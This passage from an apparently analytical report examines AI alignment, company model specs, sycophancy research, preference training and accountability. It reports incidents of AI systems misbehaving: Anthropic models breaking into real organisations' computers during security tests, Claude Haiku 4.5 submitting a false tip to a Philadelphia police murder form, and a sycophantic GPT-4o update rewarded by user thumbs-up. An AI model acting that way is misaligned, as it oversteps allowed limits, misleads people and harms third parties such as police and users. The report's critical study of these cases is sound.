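
Removing one source doesn't remove the others. LaCroix illustrates all three with software that predicts where crime will occur, so that police can decide where to patrol. The software can't observe future crime, so it learns from past arrests, which depend partly on where the police have been.

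Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but six patrols work in the first and four in the second, and each patrol makes five arrests a month. Police then record 30 arrests in the first district and 20 in the second. From these records, the software forecasts more crime in the first district and recommends moving a patrol there. The next month, police record 35 arrests in the first district and 15 in the second, so the forecast seems to have come true, though crime has not changed.

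The objective here is flawed because arrests are a poor measure of crime. Residents also can't inspect the software, so they lack the information to show what happened. The police may be satisfied with the result, while the residents, who have to live with the extra patrols, have the least power to correct it.

LaCroix calls everyone who builds, deploys, regulates or uses a system its "shareholders", and everyone it affects its "stakeholders". Many people are both, but he thinks the most serious misalignment occurs where the two groups differ, as in the police example. He also expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, has a narrow goal and serves people who mostly want the same thing, while a general chatbot serves teachers, soldiers and teenagers in many countries. The comparison is reasonable, although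 AlphaFold also had the advantage that scientists could check its predictions against known proteins.

Common training methods can obscure disagreement among raters. In preference training, developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly. If 70% of raters prefer a blunt answer and 30% a gentle one, the model may learn to be blunt with everybody. LaCroix mentions alternatives, such as "jury learning", which keeps the judgements of different evaluators separate instead of averaging them. But he thinks commercial developers have an incentive to average, because they want one consistent product they can sell everywhere.

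He concludes that alignment is a problem of governance, which institutions have to manage because engineers can't solve it once and for all. Institutions should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what would be sacrificed to align it. Regulators and liability law can limit the objectives that companies pursue. Audits and incident reports can give outsiders information, and public consultation can change who counts as a principal. Even a fair procedure of the kind Gabriel wants would deal mainly with disagreement between principals. People could vote fairly on a goal and still get software that pursues a bad approximation of it, without anyone noticing.

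LaCroix makes a stronger claim than he needs when he says that measuring degrees of misalignment is impossible in principle for sufficiently complex objectives. The welfare office can't put a single number on how well its software serves the public, but it can count the honest people it investigates. His general conclusion still holds, because somebody has to decide how many of those investigations are acceptable.

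### Who ranks above whom?

Companies that sell general-purpose models can't wait for philosophers to agree, so they have written documents setting out how their models should behave and whom the models should obey. OpenAI announced the latest version of its Model Spec in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Anthropic published the current constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and Microsoft published a draft code of conduct in September.

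Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes OpenAI's ranking, in which OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the limits, businesses that build on the model direct it within those limits, and users direct it within whatever room is left. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the ranking fundamentally unchanged from the previous edition. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports a similar order for Microsoft.

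| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution | Microsoft's draft code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Sets limits that nobody else can override | Gets the most trust, but Claude should refuse seriously unethical requests even from Anthropic | Sets "Absolute Constraints" that nobody else can override |
| Businesses that deploy the model | Direct it within OpenAI's limits | Usually get more trust than users | Come second |
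| Users | Direct it within the limits set by OpenAI and the business | Keep some protections that a business cannot remove | Come third |
| Everyone else | The model should minimise harm and attend to the people it affects | Claude should care about their interests but need not follow their instructions | Constraints cover weapons of mass harm, child safety and large-scale manipulation |

All three companies put themselves first, the paying business second and the user third, although Anthropic does not treat this order as strict. They differ more in method. Mowshowitz sees the Spec as a set of rules for action, whereas Anthropic's constitution emphasises character and virtue. Microsoft puts most weight on obedience and would rather its models fail at a task than break a rule to complete it.

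*Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, defends this kind of ranking. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that aim independently. If it trained models to obey only instructions OpenAI thought good for society, it would be judging moral questions on everyone's behalf. It prefers to leave people free to make decisions that others dislike.

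The latest edition applies the same reasoning to individual users. OpenAI doesn't want a model to follow instructions blindly or to act on its own theory of what the user really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision. In Gabriel's terms, OpenAI aligns the model mainly with users' intentions, lets it raise their informed preferences for discussion, and limits both with moral rules.

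This is a good way to avoid paternalism towards users, but it doesn't help other people affected. A landlord's agent can respect the landlord's freedom and still leave the tenant homeless. Similarly, a welfare claimant who uses the chatbot on the office's website is a user and ranks third, but has no rank when a caseworker uses the same model to sort claims.

The companies can reply that people need not give orders to a model for its rules to protect them. The red lines that OpenAI (2025) drew, which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged, forbid the use of its models for severe harms such as acts of violence. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes more ordinary examples from the new edition:

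- A user wants an airline to waive a $150 fee by any means, and the model learns that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model must not invent a death in the family.
- A user asks for a birthday invitation for a friend who has recently stopped drinking. The model suggests ramen and mini-golf, and doesn't mention the friend's sobriety to the guests.

So being aligned with users need not mean doing whatever they want at other people's expense, and these rules may help an affected person more than a place in the ranking would. But the rules work best when there is a recognisable wrong, such as a lie or a betrayed secret. Sorting benefit claims with a *w* of 1 involves neither. A model that follows every rule could still help the office sort claims this way, unless it detected that the office had left out the claimants' losses and classified that as a harm.

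The documents also differ on whether AI itself might have interests that count. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* contrasts Microsoft's statement that its models are not conscious, and so have no claim to welfare or rights, with Anthropic's statement that it is "deeply uncertain" about whether Claude can have moral status. If Claude turned out to have moral status, the people who decide whose interests count would have left out a party that cannot vote or complain to a regulator.

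### Can the public choose?

Companies could answer some of these objections by letting other people choose the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, gender, income and region, to vote on rules for a chatbot or propose their own. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

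The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution. They trained one model on it and another on a constitution that Anthropic had written. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. In tests, the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias and did equally well at language and mathematics.

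This shows that a developer can train a working model on rules the public has chosen. But the researchers kept only statements supported across different groups of participants. Some participants wanted a statement that AI should put the common good above individual preferences, and others wanted one that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The constitution includes neither. The researchers found shared values, as Gabriel and Sutrop would want, by setting aside the kind of conflict the welfare office has to resolve.

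The Meaning Alignment Institute, with OpenAI funding, took on disagreement more directly. It asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. Participants explained the values behind their opinions and then judged which values were wiser in that situation. Afterwards, 89% thought the result was fair, even if others had not judged their value the wisest. That is encouraging, because people who disagree about abortion rarely think the other side's victory is fair. But the participants were judging advice to one person, and might have been less generous about a rule that cost them money.

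OpenAI has also asked the public about the Spec itself. In 2025 it had more than 1,000 people around the world rank possible answers to difficult prompts, and compared their judgements with the Spec. They mostly agreed with it, and where they didn't, OpenAI made some of the changes they wanted and postponed or rejected others.

Microsoft has made the most recent attempt. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the company consulted experts, held focus groups with members of the public and then invited comments on its draft for six weeks. The Indian Express reports two of the questions Microsoft left open, neither of which concerns who should rank above whom: whether AI should respect a user's boundaries, and how it should treat someone in a sensitive state.

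In all of these experiments the organisers kept control of the important decisions. They chose the participants and the questions, and the companies decided what to do with the answers. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had adopted one principle from the public's constitution, on respecting the rights of disabled people. OpenAI can also change the Spec whenever it likes. Mowshowitz notes that the latest edition no longer has a section telling models to love humanity, which OpenAI had classed as guidance on style.

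The obvious reply is that somebody has to draft the rules, in a democracy as much as in a company. A developer that publishes its rules, asks people what they think and reports where it overruled them exposes itself to more criticism than one that keeps its rules secret. OpenAI can add that it leaves most choices to users, so it has less power than it seems to.

This reply justifies publishing the rules and consulting people about them, but it doesn't make the choice democratic. Voters can remove legislators who ignore them, whereas the people in OpenAI's survey could not make the company do anything. Leaving choices to users also gives no say to people who aren't users.

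A binding vote would also have drawbacks. If benefit claimants were 3% of the population, a representative sample of 1,000 would include about 30 of them, and the other 970 could outvote them on how often to investigate honest claimants. A fair process for the welfare office would probably have to give claimants more than a proportional share of the votes, or a right to object. The organisers would have to decide that before the vote, so they would need a view about whose interests matter most.

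### Can "aligned" become an excuse?

Some critics argue that talk of alignment helps developers evade accountability by shifting attention from companies to machines. If a developer attributes a harmful output to a "misaligned" model, the output may sound like a surprise, even if it resulted from decisions about which data to use, how to design the model and when to release it. The harm then looks like an unsolved scientific problem instead of something the company should be held accountable for.

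Calling a model "aligned" can also reassure a buyer who has no way to check the claim. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* gives the example of the European Parliament, which uses Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives. The Parliament relied on Anthropic's claim that its training method produces models aligned with human values, although nobody had independently evaluated the method. This may be harmless in an archive, where readers can look up the original document. If a welfare office bought software on the same basis, its claimants would bear the risk that the claim was wrong.

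Defenders of alignment can point out that a written standard makes it harder for a company to excuse its model's behavior. A company that had published nothing could say it never promised anything. But if a GPT model invents a dead relative to get a refund, the airline can quote OpenAI's own rule against doing so. Microsoft has committed to counting any violation of its code as a failure, even if the model completes its task.

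That is an advantage over the word "trustworthy" alone, but a company still writes the standard for its own models and can excuse itself for missing it. OpenAI warns that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, as Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports. The warning is honest, but it means an injured person who quotes the Spec may be quoting only an aspiration. To get more than an apology, they would need a forum in Bovens's sense, such as a court or regulator, that could hold the company to its own standard.

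Publishing a standard also helps only if developers specify whose values it contains, and researchers have often skipped that step. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* started from four influential papers, collected 576 that cited them and kept 94 that treated values as a central concern. Most of the 94 didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. The reviewers added a question about human values to their checklist because so few of the papers engaged with them. They also found that many papers used language models in place of human judges, which takes people even further out of the process.

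The sample probably exaggerates the problem. All four starting papers are about training models with human feedback, so papers citing them were likely to be about preferences. The search also ended in 2024, before the companies published their current documents. But like the review of work on trustworthiness, the sample shows that specialists can use a word for years without asking whose values it refers to.

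Still, alignment raises the question more openly than trustworthiness does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each given a public answer, which critics can dispute line by line. The companies rank the people who may give a model instructions and list things it must not do to anyone else, but go no further. The welfare office could buy a model from any of the three, use it exactly as the company intended, and still set *w* at 1.

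## Do users trust the systems that deserve it?

A welfare office that couldn't examine a model's values might instead look at how much people trust the model. This would be sensible if people mostly trusted the systems that deserve trust. Governments could then treat rising trust as a sign that AI was improving, and companies could build whatever users trusted most.

Some researchers treat increasing trust as a goal. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of 329 papers, describes distrust as a barrier to the adoption of AI. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) criticises studies that count how often programmers accept a tool's suggestions and call the result trust. A programmer may accept bad code because a deadline is close, and many programmers use tools whose accuracy they doubt. Employees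 of companies with an interest in selling such tools co-wrote some of the criticised studies.

In an international survey by Coelho and Hale about what people want from AI, respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value, as Naveed and Fain (2026) report in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. But a survey of stated preferences can't show whether people would recognise a truthful system or enjoy using one, so researchers have also run experiments.

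### Do people trust a flatterer?

Many of these experiments concern sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or approve of their behaviour too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 leading models and found that they approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

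Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had behaved like the writer of one of four such posts and read a reply that either approved of or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an approving or a disapproving chatbot.

In the live chats, people with the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated their chatbot 0.43 points higher on "performance trust" (qualities such as being capable and dependable) and 0.45 points higher on "moral trust" (qualities such as truthfulness, integrity and goodwill), on scales from 0 to 7. In the experiments with imagined quarrels, the differences in trust ranged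 from 0.47 to 0.68 points.

These differences are modest, but in the imagined quarrels they clearly favoured the worse adviser, which approved of behaviour that outside readers had condemned. The live chats are harder to interpret. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), an earlier version of the paper with the same title, one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous quarrels, so some participants were probably in the right and had good reason to distrust a chatbot that condemned them whatever they said.

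The experiments also had no neutral chatbot for comparison. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song et al., 2026) included a balanced one in an experiment with 83 people. Average trust was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced the user's opinion and 4.56 for one that opposed it. So people may dislike opposition more than they like agreement.

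Naveed and Fain found a similar dislike with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They compared its default behaviour with three versions with special instructions: an "objective" one that put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. In one test, a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. By the end, the objective version still answered 81.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version.

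Naveed and Fain then had each of 200 people discuss policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. People trusted the objective version about half a point less than the default on a five-point scale (0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.78). They didn't trust the sycophantic versions significantly more than the default, perhaps because the default was already so agreeable. However, these people were discussing opinions and never saw the accuracy test. The objective version may also have sounded colder, which could have lowered their trust.

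Flattery can also backfire. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adopted their opinion or stayed balanced, and either complimented them or kept a neutral tone. Adopting the user's opinion lowered the chatbot's authenticity rating from 4.03 to 3.55 on a seven-point scale when it gave compliments, but raised the rating from 3.71 to 4.09 when it kept a neutral tone. This combination of tone and agreement explained only about 2% of the variation in authenticity. Trust tended to be higher when the chatbot seemed more authentic.

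Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, found that people trusted a sycophantic model less than the standard one, as measured by both what they said and whether they kept using it. Her participants could check whether the model's answers were accurate. Checking whether a chatbot is right about a quarrel is much harder, which may partly explain why Cheng and colleagues found the opposite.

Together, these results suggest that quiet agreement misleads people more than obvious flattery does. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave novices two chatbots to help with technical problems, one much more sycophantic than the other. Most participants couldn't tell the chatbots apart, and they rated both as equally reliable. When the less sycophantic chatbot disagreed with one participant's mistaken theory, the participant kept believing the theory and gave the chatbot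 a low reliability rating. Anyone who seeks advice can have this problem, because the people who most need correcting are often the least able to tell that the correction is right.

### The update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI accidentally released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), during reinforcement learning the company rewards answers that do well on several measures, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

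The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the results of its other tests looked good. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, though some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and completed the release on 25 April, but began to withdraw the model three days later.

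OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, so a small bias in the ratings could affect many conversations.

This case is weaker evidence than an experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures. Users' reactions over the first weekend also helped alert the company to the mistake. But the users who tried the model before its release had given the wrong signal, and the experts' vague unease was a better guide. A slightly less sycophantic model might have pleased the same users without causing enough complaints for OpenAI to withdraw it.

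### Explanations, sources and labels

Giving people more information is an obvious remedy for trust in wrong answers, and many researchers expect explanations to help. Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers that discussed trust in connection with ethical principles, and 108 of them linked it to transparency and explainability. Many of these papers assumed that explanations would build trust, but the evidence for this was unclear. More trust would also be the wrong result if the answer was false.

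In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's answers in advance, some right and some wrong, and showed each with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources.

Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. An explanation comes from the same model as the answer and can be just as wrong, whereas a link lets people check the answer elsewhere. Links only help people who follow them, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study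 whose participants rarely did.

Some people don't read the answer carefully. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) studied 77 people who used a model seeded with plausible misinformation to answer a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and skipped understanding the task. They sometimes accepted false information even after hesitating over it. More information might not help people who notice a problem and carry on anyway.

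Another remedy is to label text written by AI. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed people messages about public policies, which changed their support for the policies by 9.74 percentage points on average. Some participants saw a label naming an AI or a human as the author. Although 94.6% of them believed the label, it did not significantly change how much the messages persuaded them.

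Cheng and colleagues got a similar result in an experiment where 801 people read replies labelled as coming from either a person or an AI system. Participants gave the supposed AI about half a point less performance trust and a full point less moral trust, but the approving replies influenced their judgement of the quarrel just as much under either label, so lower trust doesn't necessarily protect people. A label also doesn't show whether a message is right, and a reader who ignored every true statement by an AI would be making a mistake too.

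### Does preference training make models more trustworthy?

Developers could try to improve the models instead of the users. The usual method, preference training, depends on people's ratings. Since people sometimes give high ratings to flattery, this training could make a model more popular but less trustworthy.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) ran an early test of this in *More RLHF, More Trust?*. They trained four small models, three Pythia models and Llama-7B, on about 100,000 examples from a dataset released by Anthropic. Each example has a request, an answer that a human rater preferred and one the rater rejected.

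The training had two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate the preferred answers. Li and colleagues then compared two ways of using the rejected answers as well. In the older method, PPO, a separate reward model learns to give each answer a score, *r*, that predicts people's choices:

Probability that people prefer answer 1 = e^*r*₁ / (e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂)

If the scores are 2 and 1, for example, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the first answer 73% of the time. The language model then learns to write answers with high scores. The newer method, DPO, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model so that preferred answers become more likely than rejected ones. The formula has no term for truth, so whether an answer is true affects its score only if raters notice and reward it.

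Li and colleagues tested the models before and after training on five aspects of trustworthiness:

| Aspect | Test | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Does the model recognise that an act is wrong? | Better: it missed 57% of wrong acts before training and about 39% after |
| Toxicity | Does it continue a sentence in an offensive way? | Almost none |
| Bias | Does it agree with stereotypes about groups of people? | Worse: agreement rose by 150% |
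| Truthfulness | Does it avoid common falsehoods in a multiple-choice test? | Worse: accuracy fell by 25% |
| Privacy | Does it reveal personal details after a request to keep them private? | Worse: leaks rose by 12% |

The researchers suggest that training on helpful answers made the models more inclined to agree with users, which would explain why they accepted more stereotypes. It might also explain the one improvement, which was in the ethics test. The researchers asked the models whether each of 983 acts was against human morality, and all of the acts were wrong. A model that had only become more likely to answer "yes" would have seemed more ethical in this test and more prejudiced in the bias test. A better ethics test would have included some innocent acts.

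The title also overstates the role of reinforcement learning in these problems. Most of the increase in bias and the fall in truthfulness came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the models only imitated preferred answers. The privacy leaks came mainly from PPO and DPO.

The largest of these models had about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and all are far weaker than current ones. Li and colleagues expected larger models to show similar trends. Later evidence supports them on one point, that models still agree too readily. In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions gave the answer that matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time. A neutral model would do so about 50% of the time. But they didn't test the model before its preference training, so they can't show that the training caused this. OpenAI's account of April 2025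 connects user ratings to sycophancy more directly. Neither source shows whether preference training still increases bias or privacy leaks.

Developers also have more control over how truthful a model is than the early results suggest. OpenAI combines user ratings with rewards for correctness and safety, while Li and colleagues used a single general-purpose dataset. Naveed and Fain raised their model's accuracy under pressure by 22 percentage points just by changing its instructions. The model could already stand by a correct answer but often gave way by default. A company can therefore make its model more truthful, although users may rate the model lower.

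### Calibrated trust

Defenders of the trust framing can accept all of this evidence and argue that the goal should be calibrated trust, or trust that matches what a system deserves. People who trust a system too much may misuse it, and people who trust it too little may not use it when it would help. On this view, a warning succeeds when it makes people trust a bad system less.

In the hypothetical welfare office, Setting 1 of the software flags 100 claimants, of whom 40 are ineligible, so a flag is right 40% of the time. A caseworker who treats a flag as proof of fraud trusts the software far too much and may stop an honest family's payments. If her trust were calibrated, she would treat a flag as a reason to look at the file, and the same software mistakes would do less harm.

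Baltes and colleagues describe two further conditions, taken from Lee and See's work on automation. Trust should have good "resolution", meaning that it changes a lot when a system's abilities do, and it should be specific to a task or situation. General chatbots make this difficult. All four versions of GPT-5.4-mini answered 53% to 54% of ordinary test questions correctly, but their accuracy under pressure ranged from 9% to 82%. A user who had asked only ordinary questions would have had no reason to trust one version more than another.

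Trust can match a system's abilities by luck, so a match isn't enough either. Philosophers distinguish well-grounded trust, which fits what the trustee deserves, from justified trust, which rests on good evidence. A caseworker who has read a convincing but forged test report has justified trust in bad software. If she trusts good software because she likes its logo, her trust is well-grounded but not justified. Users can seldom gather the evidence themselves, which is why Manzini and colleagues want that evidence to cover the developer's practices and outside oversight as well as the system's design.

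Calibrating trust is a better goal than increasing it, but calibration requires a standard for how much trust a system deserves. Duenser and Douglas ask whether a system must meet every ethical principle to be trusted or only some, and which ones. An engineer can compare a caseworker's confidence in a flag with how often flags are right, because both are percentages. There is no such figure for how much trust an accurate but unfair program deserves.

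Under setting 2, the welfare office's software flags 35 claimants, 25 of them correctly (71%). The office could train its caseworkers to give a flag exactly 40% confidence under setting 1 and 71% under setting 2. Their trust would then be calibrated under either setting, but the office would still have to decide how much a wrongful investigation matters before it could choose one.

The standard is open to dispute even when a chatbot has only one user. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some people complained they could no longer trust ChatGPT's opinion of their work because it approved of everything, while others valued its support and used it as a kind of therapy. A flattering chatbot may deserve trust to comfort someone but not to judge their work. In Gabriel's terms, it may satisfy a user's preferences while harming their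 interests, and an assessor has to decide which matters more.

A chatbot's advice about a quarrel also affects the other person involved. Cheng and colleagues asked participants who had imagined themselves in a quarrel to write to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A user who knows all this might want only comfort, and trust the chatbot just as much as it deserves for that purpose. Whether it deserves trust as an adviser depends partly on how much it should matter that the other person doesn't get an apology.

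## What does holding people accountable for AI take, and does it work?

People would have less need to match their trust to what an AI system deserves if they could hold its builders accountable. Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, argues that nobody should need to trust AI. She sees trust as a relationship between peers, in which one believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do, and a person and a program are not peers. People can instead measure how likely a program is to do its task and, if it causes damage, hold the humans behind it to account.

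Bryson argues that people can be held accountable for AI, though some people think its complexity, autonomy and ability to learn from data make this impossible. She points out that the staff of banks and governments also learn and have autonomy, and their brains are much harder to inspect than software, yet investigators can examine their work by reading accounts and logs of who did what and why. She wants software companies to log who wrote each piece of code, when and why, and which data and libraries they used. She also wants companies to document their tests, monitor the product while people are using it, and pay for any damage unless they can prove that they took proper care.

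These duties have to fall on people, because penalties only deter beings that mind losing money, freedom or status. Bryson calls an AI system with legal personhood "the ultimate shell company", because its owners could let it take the blame and lose nothing themselves. Al argues in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* that blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn has no effect on the next route it suggests, but blaming the developers may change what they build.

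Bryson's main example is the driverless car. After every fatal crash, she writes, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did, and the company answered for it. One of those crashes supports only part of her claim. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's excellent records showed that its sensors had detected her about six seconds before the impact, and that Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving. But federal investigators took two months to publish their first findings, and prosecutors decided that Uber had no criminal liability. They instead charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

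The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the driver's position a "moral crumple zone". AIhub explains that this person absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The article adds that such people do much of the work that prevents failures, but the AI gets the credit. The Tempe driver did fail to watch the road. But the investigators also criticised Uber's safety procedures, and a good log was not enough to hold the company accountable for them in court.

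### Six parts that can each fail

Activists and researchers often warn of an "accountability gap" in AI, although, as Lechterman (2022) notes in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, they use the word "accountability" in very different ways. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, define it as answerability and give three conditions for it. The actor has to recognise the forum's authority, the forum has to be able to question the actor, and the actor's power has to have limits. They also describe the features of an accountability arrangement, including the standards the forum applies and the process it follows. Adding these to Bovens's actor, forum and consequences gives six parts to look for:

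| Part | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Somebody identifiable who has to answer | So many people contributed that each can point to another |
| Forum | A body that can demand an answer | It never hears about the harm, or depends on the actor |
| Standard | Something to judge the conduct by | It doesn't exist, or the actor wrote it and can change it |
| Record | Evidence of what happened and why | Nobody kept it, nobody read it, or the actor withholds it |
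| Judgement | A decision on whether the conduct was good enough | The forum accepts that the harm was just a technical fault |
| Consequence | Redress, a penalty or a change in behaviour | A contract rules out liability, or breaking the rule is cheaper than obeying it |

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explained many of these failures in 1996, when she identified four barriers to accountability for computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies them to machine learning.

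One barrier is the problem of many hands, which Bovens also described. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. The code had errors, the manufacturer had tested it poorly, and the machine lacked a mechanical safety lock that earlier versions had. Machine learning involves even more people. One team may define the task and choose the data, another may train and compare models, and a third may monitor the result. They may also start from another company's general-purpose model. Cooper and colleagues think investigators can still trace a harm through these stages, but that doing so takes effort.

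Companies can also present errors as "bugs", which people expect in software and can't entirely prevent. This excuse is more plausible for machine learning because it works with probabilities. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program for detecting skin cancer that was 94% accurate in tests. If it examines 10,000 people, its developers expect about 600 wrong answers and can tell anyone whose cancer it missed that this was one of them. Some errors were inevitable, but somebody decided that 94% was good enough for a medical product, and a forum can ask that person to defend the decision.

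Blaming the computer itself is another barrier to accountability. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet causes the injury but has no intentions. Cooper and colleagues think even the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" has this fault, because it assigns accountability to the technology. Ryan had the same concern about calling AI trustworthy.

The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim all the rights of an owner but use their terms of service to refuse responsibility for what their products do.

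Several of these barriers can affect a single case. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, which makes this a problem of many hands. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", according to a list of criticisms quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. That description makes them sound like a bug. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that Anthropic later published a more detailed analysis, which drew attention to how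 the models had reasoned. This analysis helps engineers, but it doesn't transfer responsibility to the models, because Anthropic had trained them.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

Another Anthropic incident that summer shows more clearly how the six parts work, because it involved one model, one website and one company. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One of the pages was one the Philadelphia police use to collect information about unsolved murders.

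The model filled in the form. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the message, in which the supposed witness remembered "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page didn't describe a suspect. The model also asked the police to get in touch but left the contact fields blank.

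News reports and the police statement give the following dates:

- 18 July 2026: the model submits the tip at 11:27 p.m.
- 28 September: Anthropic discovers it and stops the automated test.
- 7 October: Anthropic informs the police, who had known nothing about it.
- 8 October: company representatives meet police officials.
- 9 October: the police publish a statement, and Anthropic publishes a report on this and other incidents.

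The actor was easy to identify. Anthropic had built the model and was running the test, so it had no customer to blame. The forum was less straightforward. Anthropic answered to the police department. It also briefed the White House and notified every other government agency affected by the incidents in its report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). But the police could judge the company only because it had come forward. The tip had gone to spam and never reached an investigator, so the department would probably never have noticed it.

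The record existed from the first night. Anthropic had a transcript of what the model did. The police found the submission in their own files, so they could check part of the company's account, but they depended on Anthropic for the rest. From the transcript, Anthropic concluded that the model seemed to be producing example content and had not been trying to deceive anyone, though the company said further analysis might change its view.

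The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Of the 81 days between the tip and the notification, Anthropic took 72 to notice what its model had done and another 9 to tell the police. A law requiring companies to report such incidents immediately would have shortened the delay by at most nine days. Bryson is right that logs make accountability possible, but someone also has to review them.

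The standard was disputed. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms, so the model arguably broke none of its instructions. The police applied a different standard, that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to stop their systems from giving false information to law enforcement.

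Criminal law would probably not help. In Pennsylvania, it is a misdemeanour for a person to pretend to give the police information about a crime when that person knows they have none. A human who sent the same message could be prosecuted. But the model is not a legal person, and nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about the tip when the model sent it, so there may be nobody to prosecute.

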